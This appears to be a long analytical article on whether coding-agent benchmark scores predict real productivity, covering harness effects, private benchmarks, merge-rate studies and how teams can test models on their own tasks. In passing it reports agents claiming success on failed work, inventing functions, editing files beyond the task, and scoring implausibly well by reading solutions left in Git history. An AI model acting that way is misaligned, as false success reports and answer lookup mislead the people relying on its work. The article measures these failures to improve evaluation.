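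Counts that need no judgement are more reliable. Software can record whether an agent submitted a patch, whether an existing test broke, whether the agent ran any check, and what the run cost. Mehta's silent failures and TensorBench's breakages come from such records, so they are better evidence than most of the finer categories, although faults in the tests can still make them wrong.

Failure patterns may also depend on the harness as much as on the model. Vats and Golev found that failures differed between harnesses running the same model. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode and OpenHands each passed 25 of the 50 tasks, but OpenHands accepted six plausible wrong solutions and OpenCode accepted none. The same contrast appeared with MiniMax M2.5, the other model they tested.

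Zhao and colleagues found a less regular pattern in a larger experiment. In SWE-agent, loops and exhausted budgets made up 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures, 35% of GLM's and 25% of Devstral's. Moving Qwen to OpenHands reduced its share to 32%. The failure profile therefore depended on both the model and the harness, so a team can rely on a published profile only for the same combination of the two. None of the models in either study was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the profiles of current leaders may depend on the harness to a greater or lesser extent.

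### Whether behaviour explains failure

JetBrains builds its model profiles from trajectories, hoping that an agent's working habits will explain its results. On 523 tasks, Opus 4.7 solved 267 and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 254. They had the same result on 430 tasks. Of the other 93, only Opus solved 53 and only Gemini solved 40, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Plantenberg and Damonte describe Opus as strong at finding the cause of a problem and weaker at finishing the repair. Gemini was more likely to test its work, but it often kept searching after finding the relevant code, and its patches were larger than necessary. The judges found significant redundancy in 15.3% of Gemini's runs and 6.5% of Opus's. On one task that both passed, Opus took 53 steps and changed one file, while Gemini took 192 steps and also edited four files that the task didn't require it to change. A maintainer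 would probably have objected to the extra edits.

GPT-5.5 and Opus are harder to separate by score or price, since they finished 0.4 points apart and within a cent of each other per run. GPT-5.5 always ran some executable check on its work, while Opus skipped this in 23.6% of its runs. But the judges found invented functions, files or similar errors in 33.7% of GPT-5.5's runs, compared with 24.7% of Opus's. These error and checking rates come from a single harness, and the judges relied heavily on one reference solution per task, so they may have marked down valid alternatives.

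In JetBrains' data, Opus passed slightly more often when it didn't run a check than when it did. It passed 68 of the 123 runs without a check (55%) and 199 of the 400 runs with one (50%). Opus may have skipped checks mainly on easy tasks. An unchecked patch still leaves the reviewer with less evidence that it works.

Task difficulty also makes it hard to compare long and short runs. For all 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But hard tasks take every agent longer and cause more failures, so the difference could come from the tasks and may not be a good reason to stop an agent that has been working for a long time.

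To remove this effect, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. A long run is therefore a sign of a hard task, and on a given task the agents that gave up or submitted early were somewhat more likely to be wrong. Mehta similarly found slightly more silent failures on tasks with shorter runs.

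How agents used their steps was more informative than how many they took. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and so did those that spent more of the run testing (0.50). These correlations compare whole agents, so a stronger model could cause both the careful habits and the higher scores. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code was one exception, solving 78% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

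Good habits also didn't prevent agents from making fixes in the wrong place. Twelve tasks needed ten or fewer changed lines in a single file, and none of the 19 agents solved any of them. The best agent found the right file on all 12, but Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of its failures to poor judgement about where in the program to intervene.

In matplotlib-23476, for example, the plotting library doubles a figure's resolution on some screens and then saves the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again every time someone saves and reloads the figure. The human fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent read the code and identified the symptom, but it produced an incorrect patch that changed four files to try to prevent the doubling on the screen.

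## Whether higher-scoring models get more real work done

All five premises are partly false, but the conclusion could still be true. A model might lead a flawed benchmark because it is better at programming, in which case it would help the team more. Researchers have tested this by checking whether higher-scoring models also do better on other tasks in the same codebase, on a company's private code, and at producing code that developers merge.

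### Other tasks in the same codebase

Because so much of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a model that improves on the benchmark by becoming a better programmer should also improve at other work on Django. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested this at JetBrains. They built three sets of 359 tasks from one version of Django, graded by Django's own tests:

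- In generation tasks, the model writes the body of a method from its name, inputs and description.
- In completion tasks, it sees the first half of a method and writes the rest.
- In repair tasks, it receives a file with one broken method and the resulting error output, and must find and correct the method.

They also ran 341 recent puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming problems. Each model had one attempt per task and no harness.

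The models were three open ones and seven versions of them that other groups had fine-tuned on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style issues. The table shows each original model and one of its fine-tuned versions.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8% | 52.9% | 51.0% | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| Tuned: R2EGym-7B-Agent | 19.0% | 54.9% | 41.2% | 15.0% | 17.3% |
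| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| Tuned: Skywork-SWE | 38.0% | 68.8% | 57.7% | 41.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 67.4% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 61.0% |
| Tuned: DeepSWE-Preview | 42.2% | 67.7% | 44.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |

The seven tuned models gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four tests, they did worse than their original versions in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in ten, and none improved on all four. Many of these changes are too small to mean much, since one point on the Django sets is fewer than four tasks.

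The most misleading case for a buyer is R2EGym-7B-Agent. It scores 12 points higher than the untuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified but 9 to 32 points lower on every other test. An engineer choosing between the two by SWE-bench score would pick the weaker model for the work the other tests cover.

Six of the seven tuned models got worse at repair, although it would be expected to benefit most from the tuning because it also involves finding and fixing a bug. This may be because the tuning taught them to search a project and edit it over many steps, while the repair tasks supply the right file and require the answer in one reply. Two of the tuned models also sometimes ignored the required answer format, which accounts for some of the worst results. One of them fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation.

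These small models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to frontier models. The groups that tuned them mostly trained on one kind of task and reported one kind of score. Companies that build frontier models train on far more varied material and usually report gains on many benchmarks at once, which Shibaev and colleagues accept as better evidence of general improvement. The finding applies most directly to a team considering a specialised open model whose makers advertise its SWE-bench score.

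One score seems to predict another better when the tasks are more similar. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared the scores of ten base models, taken before their final training, with their SWE-bench Verified scores afterwards. Part of RepoBench, which uses code from real repositories, ranked the models in much the same order as SWE-bench Verified (a correlation of 0.83). The correlations for MBPP and HumanEval, which test writing short functions, were 0.09 and −0.39, neither distinguishable from zero with ten models.

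Even benchmarks of the same skill can disagree. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight entries that appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, which test whether agents can make software faster. The two boards put 9 of the 28 pairs of entries in opposite orders, and their correlation was 0.45. Applying GSO's scoring rule to SWE-fficiency's results raised the correlation to 0.76, so part of the disagreement came from how the boards combine results rather than from the agents.

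### A company's own code

Meta has tested models on its engineers' real requests. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns sessions with an internal coding assistant into a benchmark called Harvest. Each task pairs an engineer's exact request with the code change that Meta merged as a result. Meta can't rebuild its codebase as it stood months ago, because the tools and search indexes expire. Instead, the pipeline removes the merged change from today's code and has the model redo the work. Existing tests that fail without the change serve as hidden tests of the model's work.

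Filters reduce tens of thousands of merged changes to 132 tasks. They drop requests that no test could check, requests that name the finished change, which an agent could look up, and tests unrelated to the change. A language model does most of the sorting. In 87 of 100 cases, it classified a request as testable or not the same way two human reviewers did after discussion. Before discussion, the reviewers agreed with each other in 85.

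Harvest looks quite different from SWE-bench. Hack, a language Meta developed for its own use, accounts for 47.7% of the tasks and Python for only 18.9%, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?* The rest are in C++, Kotlin and other languages. Refactorings and new features are more common than bug fixes. Requests often assume knowledge an outsider wouldn't have, such as a tool's internal name or an example elsewhere in the code that the agent should copy.

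Five models each attempted every task three times. Jha and colleagues don't compare the results with any public leaderboard, but the three strongest models also have published scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model | Harvest | SWE-Bench Pro, makers' scores | SWE-Bench Pro, Scale's board | SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 53.4% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.1% | 57.7% | 59.1% | 50.5% |
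| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 54.2% | 46.1% | – |

The other two models did clearly worse on Harvest. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 42.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished between it and the leaders. This order is unsurprising, since Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model and Sonnet 4.5 is older than Opus 4.6.

The public boards disagree about which model leads, while the top three tie on Harvest. The makers' own scores come closest to that result, placing all three within 4.3 points of each other. Scale's board conflicts with it most, with GPT-5.4 leading Gemini by 13 points. Harvest has 132 tasks, so the margin of error on the difference between two models could be as much as 12 points. Chance could therefore hide much of a 13-point lead, though probably not all of it. A Meta manager who read the boards as showing three roughly equal models would have been right, and paying extra for the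 first-place model on any board would have gained nothing that Harvest could detect.

Meta also compared two harnesses, one of which had about three times as many tools, including better code navigation. Models consistently solved more tasks with this richer harness. Adding context files, in which engineers describe their conventions and build system, raised the simpler harness's solve rate by 6.4 points but made its runs about 32% slower. The same files didn't help the richer harness and sometimes slightly hurt it, probably because its tools already supplied the information. The solve rates of the three best models are within 1.1 points of each other, while the best and worst models are 15.3 points apart. Improving the set-up can therefore matter more than choosing among the top models, but it is unlikely to make up for a much weaker model.

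Harvest includes only requests that led to a merged change after a single message to the assistant, so it leaves out jobs that agents and engineers abandoned or had to discuss at length. The strongest models may differ most on those jobs. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) covers some of them, because it reconstructs each task from everything the developer asked for over a whole piece of work. It has 242 tasks from 61 public projects, and the best configuration solved 39.3% of them. The effect of the harness depended strongly on the model inside it.

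### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Harvest still grades with tests. A more direct check is whether developers finish more work when they switch to a higher-scoring model, but that is hard to measure because developers choose their own models. Keen or experienced developers may adopt a new model first, and they may save their hardest tasks for it.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic cut off all customers to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Until access returned 19 days later, the best Claude model available was Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro against Fable 5's 80.0%.

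Hua used the suspension as a natural experiment. Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it, so public GitHub records show who used which model. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

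The method is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (Fable users' merge rate with access − without access) − (the controls' merge rate on the same days, compared in the same way).

Suppose the Fable users' rate was 94% with the model and 92% without it, while the controls' rate was 92% and 91% in the same two periods. The estimated effect would be 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a public holiday. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if Fable 5 had not been suspended. Hua's full model also gives each developer and each day a separate baseline, and averages the periods before and after the suspension, when Fable 5 was available.

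The suspension cut Fable 5's share of the affected group's pull requests from 82.3% to 0.9%, and Opus 4.8 made up most of the difference. The merge rate was 1.4 points higher with access to Fable 5, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so access may have had no effect on the merge rate.

Hua also compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5's release. Nobody had the model in either period, so the estimate should have been zero, but it was −2.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. That difference is larger than the measured effect, so this design can't reliably detect an effect of one or two points.

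A second analysis covers five ordinary upgrades, such as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, each of which raised Anthropic's reported SWE-Bench Pro score by 5 to 18 points. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points in the following week (interval −1.9 to +0.2). In a wider set of six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). These developers chose to upgrade, which would normally make the new model look better than it is.

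Hua's data also show that raw merge rates are a poor way to rank models. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. Among pull requests from the same developer and project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Most of Opus 4.8's apparent lead came from differences in who used each model and on which projects.

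### What a flat merge rate can miss

Before the upgrades, developers merged 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so the merge rate could have risen by at most 5.5 points. More than four-fifths of the developers who switched had already merged all of theirs.

Merging is also weak evidence of quality in this sample. Hua checked 2,019 pull requests and found that authors had merged 95% themselves and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. METR's experiment with SWE-bench patches showed that maintainers who review other people's code are much harder to satisfy. A better model's cleaner code might matter more to them.

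Hua anticipated the objection about room to rise and looked at outcomes that could still improve. Before the upgrades, developers merged about 77% of pull requests within an hour, and that share didn't change afterward. The share that failed an automated check didn't fall either. These results make a large hidden benefit less likely. But the interval for the weekly count of merged pull requests, the outcome closest to what a manager wants to know, reaches +10.2%, which for a team of ten would be about one extra engineer's output.

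The measure also leaves out the developer's time. If a stronger model needs two corrections where the older one needed six, the pull request merges either way, and the time saved doesn't appear in the data unless the developer uses it to open more pull requests.

Hua's explanation for the null result is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. After the upgrades, their pull requests had descriptions of about the same length, mentioned about as many files and included about as many new features, so the developers don't seem to have tried harder tasks. But a week is a short time to find out what a new model can do. The affected developers in the suspension study had even less time, because Fable 5 was available for three days before the ban. In the two weeks after it returned, they used it for only about a quarter of their pull requests.

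Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Hua found that developers merged pull requests that name the model about as often as those that don't. But no one can see which agent wrote most of the affected developers' other work during the ban, or whether those developers switched to another company's model.

### Gains from adopting an agent at all

Studies of whether to use a coding agent, rather than which model to use, have found much larger effects. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They used data on colleagues who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests engineers using them in the second week of January 2026 would have merged without them. Adopters merged 24% more than this estimate over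 the next four months (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), with no significant fading. This gain came on top of the AI assistance that Microsoft's engineers already had in their editors.

That whole interval lies above Hua's interval for an upgrade. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since one covers four months at a single company and the other single weeks on public GitHub. Adoption at Microsoft was also voluntary, and counting pull requests favours people who split their work into small pieces. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues treated October 2025 as the adoption date, they found a change of −1.1%, which suggests that the adopters weren't already pulling ahead. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. Smaller experiments have been less favourable, including one they cite in which AI tools made 16 developers 19% slower.

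*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence against Hua. It compares adopters of coding tools on GitHub with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in weekly commits (saved code changes) levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. The paper also cites a study of the code editor Cursor, where weekly messages to agents rose 44% after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks, so at least some developers do give a better model harder work.

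Claude Code may have improved over the same months, and a rise in commits does not necessarily mean a rise in finished software. Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrink at every stage from writing code to releasing it. Adopting agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. They attribute the shrinkage to steps that people still do, such as review. If a better model mainly speeds up writing code, it could raise commits substantially while its effect on merged work is hard to detect, so the findings of Hua and of Demirer and colleagues could both be right.

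### When a large gap does carry over

Public scores are probably informative when the gap between models is wide. In the Django experiment, the untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder beat the 7-billion-parameter version on SWE-bench Verified and on all four other tests. Shibaev and colleagues, who criticize leaderboards, say that models in a stronger class tend to win on most tasks, but that scores are unreliable for choosing between close models. Jha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from Meta's private code. They trust the separation between tiers but advise readers not to choose a model by its rank within the top tier.

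Hua's upgrades seem to be an exception, with no visible effect from gaps of 5 to 18 points, probably because the developers picked their own tasks and merged nearly everything, which left a stronger model little room to do better. Harvest leaves more room because it gives every model the same tasks, and even the best model fails about 42% of them. If Fable 5 kept its full 11-point lead on the hardest fifth of the work done by Hua's developers and had no lead on the rest, its overall lead would be about 2 points, which is inside Hua's interval. A team whose backlog consists mostly of such hard tasks would see a lead much closer to 11 points.

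## Comparing models on a team's own tasks

A model fits a team if it does well on the team's mix of tasks, in the team's harness, at a price the team accepts, and with failures the team can catch. No public leaderboard can measure this, because every part of it depends on the team. A team can judge fit better by examining published scores more closely and running its own test.

### What to ask of a published score

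Ganhotra proposes a rule for anyone who publishes scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail is a record that would accompany each score and state:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- which details the hidden tests require although the task never mentions them
- what the publisher did to keep answers from leaking to the models
- how uncertain the score still is
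- a second score, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

The second score could change how buyers interpret the first. For example, the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified average about 75% on the whole benchmark but 88% on the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu did not flag as too strict.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but Ganhotra points out that it published its findings without a verdict on each task. Other testers therefore can't rescore models on the sound tasks alone. OpenAI also noted beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation, but a buyer can't tell from that how many points to subtract.

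A leakage check also needs a fair comparison. Models name the right file more often for SWE-bench Verified tasks than for issues from elsewhere. This could be memorisation, but it could also be because OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified issues for their clarity, and a clear issue makes the file easier to find. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) therefore compares benchmark tasks with other public issues from the same projects, chosen without looking at the results.

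Vendors also cite internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect. Ganhotra lists three recent cases. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", but did not give rivals' scores or describe the tasks. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor on an internal test of autonomous coding. Cursor announced its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench.

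Ganhotra wants the same audit trail for vendors' private tests. A vendor could supply most of it, including the number of removed tasks and the margin of error, without revealing a task. Without an audit trail, OpenAI's 4.6-point gain is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 improves on GPT-5.4, because OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the test and decided whether to publish the result. The gain is not evidence about another company's model. A team's own test is just as private, but the people who rely on it can inspect every task.

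### Drawing the tasks

Databricks, a data and AI company, built such a test from its own codebase, which has millions of lines in more than ten languages. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe choosing recent merged pull requests that were written by people, came with good tests, and touched only a few modules. They also made sure the set covered the company's range of work, from backend services to web pages.

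These filters exclude some of the same work that public benchmarks exclude, such as large migrations. The rule about human authors may also leave few tasks to use at a company where agents write most of the code.

Teams can also build tasks from recorded agent sessions. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* describes SessionFarmer, a tool that matches developers' conversations with agents to the commits that followed and turns each piece of work into a task. From 375 sessions at one company, it produced 56 tasks (32 bug fixes, 22 features and two refactorings). Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed half of these tasks and accepted the task description in all 52 reviews that reached that stage.

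How a team picks its tasks can favour one model. The programmer ezyang (2025) adds a task to a personal benchmark only when a leading model has failed it. This is an easy way to find out whether a new model has overcome the old one's weaknesses, but it is unfair to the old model, whose successes never enter the set. Merged work from agent sessions has the opposite bias, because it includes mostly tasks that the team's current model finished. A random draw from all recent work is fairer, even if the team has to write some of the tests itself.

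### Wording the request

Keeping the original wording shows how well a model handles the way the team's engineers phrase requests. But the first message is often only the start of a request. In SessionFarmer, 87.6% of tasks depended on something the developer added or changed later. For work that spanned several sessions, task descriptions written from the first message alone covered only 26% of the requirements, while those written from the whole conversation covered 75%.

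If the prompt includes only the engineer's first request, hidden tests that check later requirements would fail an agent for not guessing them. A reasonable compromise is to add the later instructions that the tests depend on, keeping the engineer's own words throughout.

Pull request descriptions tend to explain the solution, so they need rewriting before a team uses them to test models. Databricks rewrote them to state the problem and any constraints, and cut passages such as explanations of why a fix was right.

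### Running the candidates

Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* recommends one standard harness for comparing models, and products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do. A team choosing a tool should test each model in the harness it would use, such as Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. It should also hold the version, reasoning setting, time limit and machine constant, because changing any of these can change the score.

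The choice of harness can affect cost even when it doesn't affect quality. Gaba and colleagues ran the same models at the same settings in their makers' harnesses and in Pi, a simple open-source harness. Quality was the same, but the cost per task differed more than twofold in some cases, mainly because Pi sent the model about a third as much text on each turn.

Every candidate should attempt every task, so that the team can compare results task by task. The agents must also have no way to look up the answer. After a few models scored implausibly well, Databricks found that the merged solution was still in the working copy's Git history and cut off the agents' access to that history.

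### Checking the grader

A team should check its tests on patches whose quality it already knows. SessionFarmer does this automatically:

1. The original solution must pass three times in a row.
2. The unchanged code must fail.
3. Several copies of the solution, each with one requirement deliberately broken, must all fail.
4. An agent that has seen only the task description attempts the task. The agent that wrote the tests then reads the result and, if it disagrees with the tests' verdict, revises them.

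The fourth check catches tests that accept only the original programmer's solution. Databricks engineers looked for this fault by hand. They found a test that required an exact string from a program whose output varies, and rewrote it to check behaviour instead. They did not let a language model judge correctness, because they had found that it favours answers that sound right.

Automatically converting old changes into tasks doesn't have to distort a comparison. In *Change2Task* (2026), four agents each attempted 200 original tasks and their converted versions three times. They succeeded in 975 of 2,400 attempts on the originals and 977 of 2,400 on the conversions, and ranked in the same order on both.

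Passing the tests is only part of what a team wants. SessionFarmer also has a language model review each patch for clarity, design and consistency with the project. This reviewer rejected 2.1% of the patches that passed the tests on public projects, but 12.6% of those that passed on the company's own code. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the company's tests in 36 of 168 runs in each of Codex and OpenCode, but the reviewer rejected one of the 36 passing patches from Codex and ten of the 36 from OpenCode.

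### Recording the results

For each attempt, the team should write down:

- whether the agent submitted a patch, and whether it passed
- for a failure, whether the agent claimed success and whether it broke existing code
- the full cost, including retries
- the minutes an engineer spent reviewing the patch, without knowing which model wrote it

A team has to measure cost from its own runs, because the price per token is a poor guide. Claude Opus 4.8 costs about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens on Databricks' tasks. Sonnet cost $2.09 per task and completed 81% of them, while Opus cost $1.94 and completed 87%. That works out to $2.58 per completed task for Sonnet and $2.23 for Opus.

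Gaba and colleagues also report that GLM 5.2, an open model, statistically tied with Opus at $1.28 per task. They don't give the number of tasks or the margin of error, so readers can't tell how close the tie is. Databricks has a stake in the result because it offers GLM through its service.

### What forty tasks can show

Suppose model A passes 24 of 40 tasks and model B passes 20. A appears to lead by ten points. Suppose also that the two models differ on ten tasks, and that A wins seven of them and B three. McNemar's test gives these p-values for that split and for two wider ones:

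| Split of ten discordant tasks | A's lead on 40 tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 10 points | 0.34 |
| 8 to 2 | 15 points | 0.11 |
| 9 to 1 | 20 points | 0.02 |

Ten flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time. The 95% interval on A's lead runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the team can't conclude from this test that A is better, or that the models are equal. If the two cost the same, A is still the sensible choice. If A costs twice as much, the test is only weak evidence that it is worth the extra money.

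The next table shows roughly how many tasks a team needs for an 80% chance of a significant result if the models differ on a quarter of the tasks.

| True lead | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 |
| 15 points | 85 |
| 10 points | 195 |
| 5 points | 780 |

With 40 tasks, the exact test would detect a true ten-point lead only about 15% of the time. A test set this small can reveal a large difference but can't rank close competitors. The Belgian research centre imec compared three harnesses in-house and found that they differed by only two or three solved tasks. It advised readers to use whichever harness they prefer. That is reasonable if the harnesses perform equally well, but a comparison this small could have missed a real ten-point difference.

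Cost differences are easier to detect than differences in pass rate, because every task provides a cost comparison, while only tasks that one model passes and the other fails separate the pass rates. With only eight tasks, the p-value is below 0.01 if one model is cheaper on all of them.

### More tasks or more runs

Running every task again also reduces luck, but usually by less than adding tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the reason as a formula. For *N* tasks with *R* runs each, the variance of a score is

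(*B* + *W*/*R*)/*N*,

where *B* is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and *W* is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only *W*. More tasks shrink both.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how small *W*, the variation between runs of the same task, can be. A small model attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 every time and passed ten every time, and the other 35 gave mixed results. Variation between runs made up about 34% of the variance of a single run's score, so even unlimited reruns would narrow the margin of error by only 19%, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29%.

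The balance is different when a team compares two models on the same tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the choice of tasks and the variation between reruns would have mattered about equally with one run per task. Doubling the number of tasks would still be better than running each task twice, but it would also cost more because the new tasks have to be prepared. If *B* and *W* are equal, the best number of runs per task is the square root of the cost of preparing a task divided by the cost of running it once.

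Suppose preparing each task takes an engineer an hour, which costs $100, and running both models on it once costs $4. The formula gives √(100/4), or five runs per task. Three runs are nearly as good, since for the same total budget they give 28% less variance than one run, while five give 31% less. If the team already has hundreds of usable tasks, running both models once on each task is better.

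Rerunning a task doesn't count as adding another task. In an experiment in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), each configuration ran five tasks three times. The analysis combined the three results for each task into one score, which left five paired observations, not 15.

A team also can't expect to settle very small gaps between models by testing on its own tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the whole set, and a one-point gain about 36.

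### A cheaper set for repeated comparisons

Teams also need comparisons after they have chosen a model, for example when they change their agent's instructions. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a way to choose a small set of tasks for these comparisons. Conn used published results from DeepSWE, which ran 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 113 tasks, four times each.

For each task, DeltaSelect draws one of the four runs for each combination and correlates those results with the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. It repeats this 10,000 times and ranks the task by the correlation that 95% of the draws exceed. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached 0.5, and only two exceeded 0.7, so a single run of most tasks predicts the overall score poorly. DeltaSelect then takes tasks from the top of the ranking until it uses up the budget. It scores each attempt by the share of new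 tests that pass, because a pass-or-fail score ignores partial progress.

Conn tested the method on two models that are 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark. Conn calculates that one run of nine tasks would be enough to distinguish them and would cost $113, while the full set of published runs cost $3,064. This projection uses the same data that Conn used to choose the tasks, so it is probably optimistic. Conn also hasn't shown that the chosen tasks work better than the same number picked at random.

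Conn then used eight selected tasks to improve a set of agent instructions over 13 evaluations that cost $27.86 in total. The final version cost 58% less to run than the first and was cheaper on all eight tasks (p = 0.008). Its score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but that gain could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Without the instructions, the same model at the next higher reasoning setting scored 45.5% and cost less than the final version.

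The published figures also did not match Conn's results in the Codex harness. At medium reasoning, DeepSWE's data predicted a score of 19.4% on the eight tasks, but the model scored 45.5%, and costs were 1.5 to 3.5 times the estimates. A team therefore has to run its current set-up on the chosen tasks before it tests a change.

Conn designed DeltaSelect to compare two versions of one system and warns against using it to rank models. The tasks in DeltaSelect also come from a public benchmark, so they may not resemble the team's work.

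### Cost, speed and faulty graders

Even a 40-task comparison may be expensive for a small team. At Databricks' prices of up to about $2 per task, running one candidate on 40 tasks would cost up to about $80. The engineers' time would cost far more: an hour per task at $100 an hour comes to $4,000. A team that spends a few hundred dollars a month on models has little reason to run such a comparison.

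A reusable test is more useful because companies replace their models so quickly. Once the tasks exist, the team only has to run them again for each new model, and it can have a result within a day or two. The tasks become less representative as the codebase changes. If the team keeps adjusting its prompts to suit the same 40 tasks, the prompts will also start to fit those tasks too closely, so the team should keep some tasks out of that tuning and add new ones.

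A more serious objection is that a team's graders may be as bad as the public ones. SessionFarmer audited 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision, using GPT-6 Astra to judge which patches were correct. The original tests rejected 68% of correct patches from one model and 81% from another. The revised tests still rejected 34% and 49%, and accepted more wrong patches than the original tests did. The 30 tasks were difficult cases, and GPT-6 Astra may have misjudged some patches.

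When measured by the same method, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 33% of correct patches and DeepSWE's tests rejected 28%. DeepSWE's tests also passed wrong code in 17% of all runs, whereas an audit by its maker, Datacurve, had reported 0.3%. The two audits used different judges and models, so the gap doesn't show which figure is right, but a buyer shouldn't rely on Datacurve's figure alone.

A team's small set of tasks is easier to check by hand. Only tasks that one model passes and the other fails affect which model leads, so in the 40-task example an engineer could settle most doubts by reading both models' patches for ten tasks. When both models fail a task, a quick look will show whether the task's test is at fault. Wang and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch hidden assumptions in complex tasks, so a team could have an AI agent look for them, as the researchers did, and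 ask an engineer to confirm what it finds.

### Informal trials and public boards

JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* advises individual developers and small teams not to build a benchmark, because it is "too much of a hassle". It suggests trying several models on daily work instead, which may be more informative than a rigorous benchmark of irrelevant tasks. Daily work has the right mix of tasks and uses the developers' own harness and codebase.

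The results are hard to judge. Goedecke writes in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that people can easily fool themselves about a model based on how it feels to use. He took three months to recognise that GPT-5, which was poorly received at launch, was strong at coding with tools. He now often gives a strong model the same task he is working on himself, so a failure wastes little time, but he still has to do the work.

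An informal trial can be much more reliable if the engineer gives the same request to two models, has someone hide which model wrote each patch, and records a preference before finding out. Ten preferences split 9 to 1 are as convincing as ten discordant tasks split the same way, and a 7 to 3 split is equally weak in both cases. The trial can't reveal mistakes that surface weeks later, but a team could collect ten comparisons in a week of ordinary work.

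A public board is often enough, especially for drawing up a shortlist. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* shows cost and time per task beside the scores for 65 models, so a team can discard those that are far behind or too expensive before testing. Many engineers already work this way. A speaker at AI Engineer's 2026 World's Fair conference said they had not met an engineer in six months who chose a model on leaderboards alone.

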